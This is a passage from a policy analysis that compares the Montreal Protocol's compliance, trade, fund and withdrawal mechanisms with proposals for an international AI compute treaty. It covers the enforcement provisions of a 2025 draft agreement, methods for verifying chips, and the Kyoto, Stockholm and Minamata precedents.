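The signatories could improve this without a treaty by setting up a small committee to receive incident reports and publish which members had sent theirs. In 1996, Victor recommended a similar start for the climate convention, arguing that a committee that handles routine questions early builds the experience and legitimacy it will need for harder cases. The ozone committee did little in its first two years and spent most of the next few trying to obtain data, before Russia's case arrived.

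### Enforcement in the 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote their enforcement articles for deliberate breaches that a committee meant to help countries comply could not handle. A government accused of breaking the rules must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they modeled the articles, allows up to ten days for an explanation. If the explanation is not good enough, the Executive Council can order extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

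Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They are meant as a last resort against an attempt to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, they come after sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The country that acts must publish its reasons, name its targets and stop when the threat ends. Other members agree not to retaliate. The cited precedents are the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

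The draft also allows challenge inspections. Once the council calls for one, a country has 24 hours to let inspectors into the suspected site, and inspectors or officials from another member may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. Each country can face at most twenty challenge inspections a year.

Even these deadlines are long compared with a training run. If an accused government used its full five days and the council then acted immediately, inspectors would arrive on the sixth day, by which time the 10,000 H100s could have finished two banned runs. A complaining country could save time by asking for an inspection at once. The draft relies mostly on constant monitoring to stop a run before it finishes.

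A more serious weakness is the council's consensus rule, which would let the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself. If one did, the other would have to accept the breach or take a Protective Action alone. Such an action needs "credible evidence", but no outside body has to confirm the evidence first. The council reviews each action afterwards, but the member that acted could block a finding that the action was wrong. If one nuclear-armed state mistakenly struck another's data centre, the strike could itself cause a disaster.

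The ozone rule that bars an accused party from drafting the recommendations on its own case would help here. The treaty's technical body could publish its inspectors' findings without the consent of the government concerned, while the council kept control of sanctions and force. The treaty could also list reversible measures, such as a stop on new chip deliveries, that would take effect automatically if a government refused entry to inspectors. Washington and Beijing might still reject these terms, but they would be giving up less than they would by accepting majority votes on sanctions.

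### What inspectors can check

These responses all depend on someone detecting the breach. The table follows the 2025 assessment by Scher and colleagues, who described verification research as still at an early stage.

| Question | Main methods | How well they work |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the large clusters? | Sales records, electricity use, satellite images, intelligence | Fairly well for large sites, poorly for small or scattered ones |
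| How many chips are at a declared site? | Visits, cameras and seals | Well, if the owner allows access |
| Are the chips training a model or running one? | Measurements of power, heat and network traffic; limits on connections between chips | Promising with 2025 methods, but new training methods could change the signs |
| Does the work match the declaration? | Inspectors repeat part of the declared work | Possible in principle, but needs access to code and data |
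| Is a finished model doing banned research? | Monitoring of what users ask and receive | Unclear |

The thousands of chips in a training run exchange data constantly, while chips answering users' questions need much less contact with one another. Slow cables could therefore let a company serve customers while making large-scale training impractical. Inspectors would repeat a sample of the work by running the declared code on the declared data, using chips they trust, and comparing the results with the owner's. A mismatch would suggest that the owner had done something else.

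Remote checks are less dependable than on-site inspections. Scher and colleagues want inspectors on site at first because current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners bypass monitoring. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that could show which country a chip was in, but customers would choose whether to install it, so someone who wanted to hide chips would decline.

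The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, and similar equipment could monitor racks of chips, but not at sites inspectors don't know about. Employees might reveal a hidden site, and the draft agreement would protect them from retaliation, cancel secrecy clauses in their contracts and offer them and their families asylum. Whistleblowing is probably the nearest AI equivalent to the air measurements that exposed the CFC-11 factories, though it depends on someone being willing to take the risk.

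A rule requiring owners to turn chips off is the easiest to verify, because inspectors could check compliance with seals and electricity meters. But turning chips off is expensive for the owner, so governments might accept the rule for sites under suspicion well before they accepted it for every site that inspectors could not fully check.

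## What happens when only some of the mechanisms are copied?

The ozone committee can threaten a country with losing money or trade only because the treaty has a fund and trade bans. Other mechanisms in the treaty depend on each other too. The Montreal Protocol lacked several of them until 1990, and three later pollution treaties share only part of its design. These cases suggest what happens when a mechanism is missing, although the later treaties also dealt with pollutants that were harder to give up than CFCs.

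### The London bargain of 1990

The 1987 Protocol offered developing countries a ten-year delay and a loose promise of help with technology, but no fund. China and India stayed out. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, counts twelve CFC factories in China in 1989 and four in India. Growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil threatened to double the 1986 baseline even if all four kept to the treaty.

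India and China both sent delegates to the parties' meeting in London in June 1990. According to UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), Britain offered at least $9 million for a new fund, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) reported that the parties agreed to a fund of up to $240 million over three years, with a quarter of it coming from the United States. They also strengthened the article on technology. India's delegate said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. She and her Chinese counterpart promised to recommend it to their governments.

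China joined the Montreal Protocol on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992, according to UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2010). Pfluger dates both decisions to June 1990, but by then the delegates had only promised to recommend joining.

Pfluger concludes that money and technology mattered most to both China and India. China's refrigerator makers wanted to keep their export markets, while its foam makers sold mainly at home and had little reason to change without grants. About two-thirds of India's users were small or informal businesses, and its officials feared depending on chemicals that India could not make. The threat of trade sanctions also influenced India.

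The effects of money and trade are hard to separate at the London meeting, because the parties also extended the ban on exports to non-members there. India joined about six months before that ban began. Smaller countries had needed less persuasion. More than twenty of the 54 parties represented in London were developing countries, including Brazil, Mexico and Thailand, so the OECD's claim that very few developing countries had joined by then is too strong. Some may have expected a fund, but they joined before the parties had agreed to create one.

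The promise to transfer technology was weaker than it looked. Chris Patten, the British minister who chaired the meeting, told Parliament that governments could not guarantee transfers of technology they did not own (Hansard, 1990). Governments that promised to share AI models would have the same problem. Funding was also slow. Sharma (1995) reported in *The phase continues* that India had received just over $10 million towards a phase-out expected to cost the fund $2 billion. India stayed in the treaty, and by then leaving would have exposed it to the trade bans.

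The donors did not want to set a precedent. UNEP's *Decision II/8*, which created the fund, states that it is "without prejudice" to future arrangements on other environmental issues. Developing countries that ask for an AI fund can cite the ozone fund as an example but not as a commitment.

### Kyoto: limits and penalties without trade bans

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions. Like the ozone treaty, it combined several gases into a weighted total and had a compliance committee. The committee's enforcement branch could suspend a country from selling emission credits. If a country exceeded its limit, the branch could also deduct 1.3 times the excess from its next allowance.

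The Kyoto Protocol had no trade measures against non-members and set no limits for developing countries, whereas the ozone treaty gave them limits that took effect later. The United States signed Kyoto but never ratified it. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* suggests that strict, collectively negotiated targets probably discouraged Washington. American senators had also objected to the lack of limits on developing countries.

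The enforcement branch had some power over countries that wanted to trade credits. In April 2008 it suspended Greece's trading rights because the country kept poor records of its emissions, and Greece regained them that November. Canada had less to lose. It had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2010 they were about 17% above it. The government estimated that buying enough credits would cost about C$14 billion. Canada gave notice of its withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later, 16 days before the period covered by the limit ended.

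Under Kyoto, the other members had no trade measure to use against Canada, and the deduction would have applied to a future allowance that Canada no longer needed. Canada had been the first country to ratify the London Amendment to the ozone treaty, six days after the meeting closed, but cutting oil and gas emissions would have cost it much more than giving up CFCs did.

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, found that all 36 countries that kept their targets had complied, although nine needed credits from elsewhere. The collapse of industry in the former communist countries had made many of the targets easy to meet. World emissions kept rising, mostly in countries without limits. Kyoto's members therefore complied fairly well, but the treaty did a poor job of covering the countries that mattered.

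### Stockholm: a panel without binding adjustments

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals such as DDT that last for years and build up in animals and people. A committee of 31 experts reviews each proposed chemical in stages, from its basic properties to the costs of controlling it, and the parties then decide whether to list it. The list has grown from 12 chemicals to more than 30.

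Countries register for the exemptions they need. Most registrations expire after five years unless the parties extend them, and once no country is registered for a use, none can register for it again. An AI treaty could copy that last rule to stop old exemptions from returning.

The convention has no equivalent of the ozone treaty's binding adjustments. A party can reject a new listing, and some countries, including China and India, are bound only by the listings they ratify. India approved seven chemicals in 2020, at least one of them eleven years after the parties had listed it. The parties did not agree on a compliance procedure until 2023. The United States has never ratified the convention.

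Levels of the original chemicals have fallen in air and in breast milk, but the convention is only partly responsible because many countries had banned them before it existed. Its clearest success is the steady growth of its list of chemicals, which shows that an expert committee can work without strong enforcement, although the committee cannot make a reluctant government accept its conclusions.

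### Minamata: trade rules with little pressure

The 2013 Minamata Convention on mercury bans new mercury mines, sets phase-out dates for products such as some batteries and thermometers, and has a compliance committee of fifteen members. Countries can register for temporary exemptions, and poorer ones can get financial help.

The Minamata Convention's trade rules resemble Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol but are much less strict. A member may export mercury to a non-member that consents in writing and certifies that it protects health and the environment and will use the mercury only for permitted purposes. Exports between members also need written consent, so non-members face little more than the added certification requirement.

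More than 150 countries, including the United States, China and India, have joined the Minamata Convention on Mercury without a strong trade threat. But its duties are also lighter than the ozone treaty's. It sets no national limits on emissions, and for small-scale gold mining, the largest source, it requires only a plan to reduce mercury use and, where feasible, end it. UNEP estimates that this mining produced about 38% of mercury emissions to the air from human activity in 2015. The convention has been in force only since 2017, which is too short a time to judge its effect on pollution. Its wide membership mainly shows that governments will join a treaty with modest duties.

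### Leaving a treaty

UNEP's *Article 19* lets a party to the Montreal Protocol give notice of withdrawal four years after taking on the first CFC limit, and the party leaves a year later. UNEP's *Decision II/6* clarifies that the four years start on the date the party must begin complying. For developing countries that was July 1999, when the freeze began, so India could not have given notice until July 2003. This rule stopped a country from collecting grants during the grace period and leaving just before its own limits began.

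The parent convention may offer a way around this rule. UNEP's *Article 19* of the Vienna Convention also makes a party wait four years before giving notice, but counts from the day the convention takes effect for that party. A state that leaves the convention also leaves its protocols. Under that wording, India could have given notice in June 1995 and left both treaties a year later. Drafters of an AI convention with protocols would need to make the exit rules of the convention and its protocols match.

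Finke notes that no state has used either clause. That may be because a country that left would lose access to the fund and face the trade bans as a non-party, and it may have little to do with the waiting periods. Canada faced nothing similar when it left the Kyoto Protocol.

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from an AI treaty that caps training compute. This number is based on a scenario in which a non-member has bought enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so members that gave notice at once could leave the treaty in time to stay ahead. Four months is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites.

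The calculation assumes that members notice the construction as soon as it starts. If they noticed it two months late, they would still be bound for two months after the data centre opened, which is plenty of time for the outsider to finish a training run. Finke mentions that monitoring might warn members sooner but does not rely on it. A short notice period also makes it easier for a member to leave for less defensible reasons, such as wanting to overtake the others. Finke would drop the clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

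The main proposal for penalising withdrawal is the MIRI team's rule on neutralising chip clusters, which would be hard to enforce against a major power that had just rejected the treaty. Members would need some control over the chips before anyone gave notice of withdrawal. Finke describes other researchers' idea that members could hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and halt it by withholding them, but assumes no such system will exist.

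If a treaty is too hard to leave, governments might refuse to join, or stay in it and cheat. Finke thinks states are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little freedom.

### Devices that depend on each other

The table lists what each ozone device would need in an AI treaty.

| Device | What it needs | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Trade bans on non-members | Goods that customs officers can count and recognise, and the main suppliers as members | Outsiders buy the goods elsewhere |
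| Adjustable limits | Regular estimates from an expert panel, and a vote that one state cannot block or an automatic cut | The cap weakens while members argue |
| Exemptions | A panel to test each request, and expiry dates | Applicants judge their own needs |
| Later deadlines | The same final limit for everyone, and controls on where chips go | Companies move to exempt countries |
| Fund | Donors who gain from other countries' membership, and costs that auditors can check | The fund relies on voluntary pledges |
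| Compliance committee | Reliable data, and money or trade rights that members can withhold | A country can ignore the committee or leave |
| Withdrawal rule | Benefits that only members receive | Leaving costs little |

An expert panel is the easiest device to set up alone, as the Stockholm committee suggests. Reporting rules are also useful without the rest.

Finding willing donors would be particularly hard for an AI fund. Rich countries paid to close CFC factories in developing countries because every tonne of CFCs damaged their own ozone layer too. Most developing countries are not training frontier models, so donors gain little from their restraint today. Donors gain more from preventing banned projects from moving there, but payments for that purpose may be harder to explain to voters.

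### Limits agreed by the United States and China alone

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would allow a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and no other state joined. Epoch AI estimates that the two countries together have about 82% of the world's AI compute.

| Device | Could the two countries use it? |
|---|---|
| Limit on training runs | Yes, if each accepts the other's inspections |
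| Adjustable limits | Yes, within days if they agree, but either can block a change |
| Expert panel | Yes, with equal numbers from each side and perhaps a neutral chair |
| Exemptions | For some safety research; military requests would probably become trades |
| Trade bans | Only partly, because other countries make the chips and the equipment |
| Later deadlines | Not needed between the two of them |
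| Fund | Not between the two, since neither needs a grant to comply |
| Compliance committee | Only as a place to negotiate |

A tiny fraction of the chips outside the treaty would still be enough for a banned run. American companies could also move their largest runs abroad. The treaty could reduce this risk by covering chips that each member country's companies own anywhere in the world, but it would still not cover chips owned by a French or Emirati company.

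The United States could restrict many foreign-made chips through its existing export rules, and China could withhold Huawei's chips. But third countries could not join the treaty, so refusing to sell them chips would be an ordinary sanction. The two governments could instead follow Article 4, paragraph 8 of the ozone treaty and sell to any country that complied with the cap and let inspectors verify it.

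If an AI agreement had only two parties, its compliance committee could not bar the accused government from drafting the findings, because only the accuser would be left to write them. The closest precedent is the Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials discussed compliance with their 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States accused the Soviet Union of building an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet Union did not admit the breach until 1989. A dispute that long would outlast a banned AI training run, which could be over in days.

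The main penalty for leaving a treaty between the United States and China would be its collapse. If either country left, the other would be free to train larger models. That threat could deter both governments as long as each feared the other's progress more than it wanted its own. The threat would not restrain a third country, so a two-country treaty would need Finke's withdrawal clause more than a wider one would.

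Adding the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, with a separate arrangement for Taiwan, would bring in the main suppliers of advanced chips, memory and chipmaking equipment. The threat to withhold chips from outsiders would then be serious. Countries such as India and Brazil might respond as China and India did in 1990, by asking what they would get for joining.
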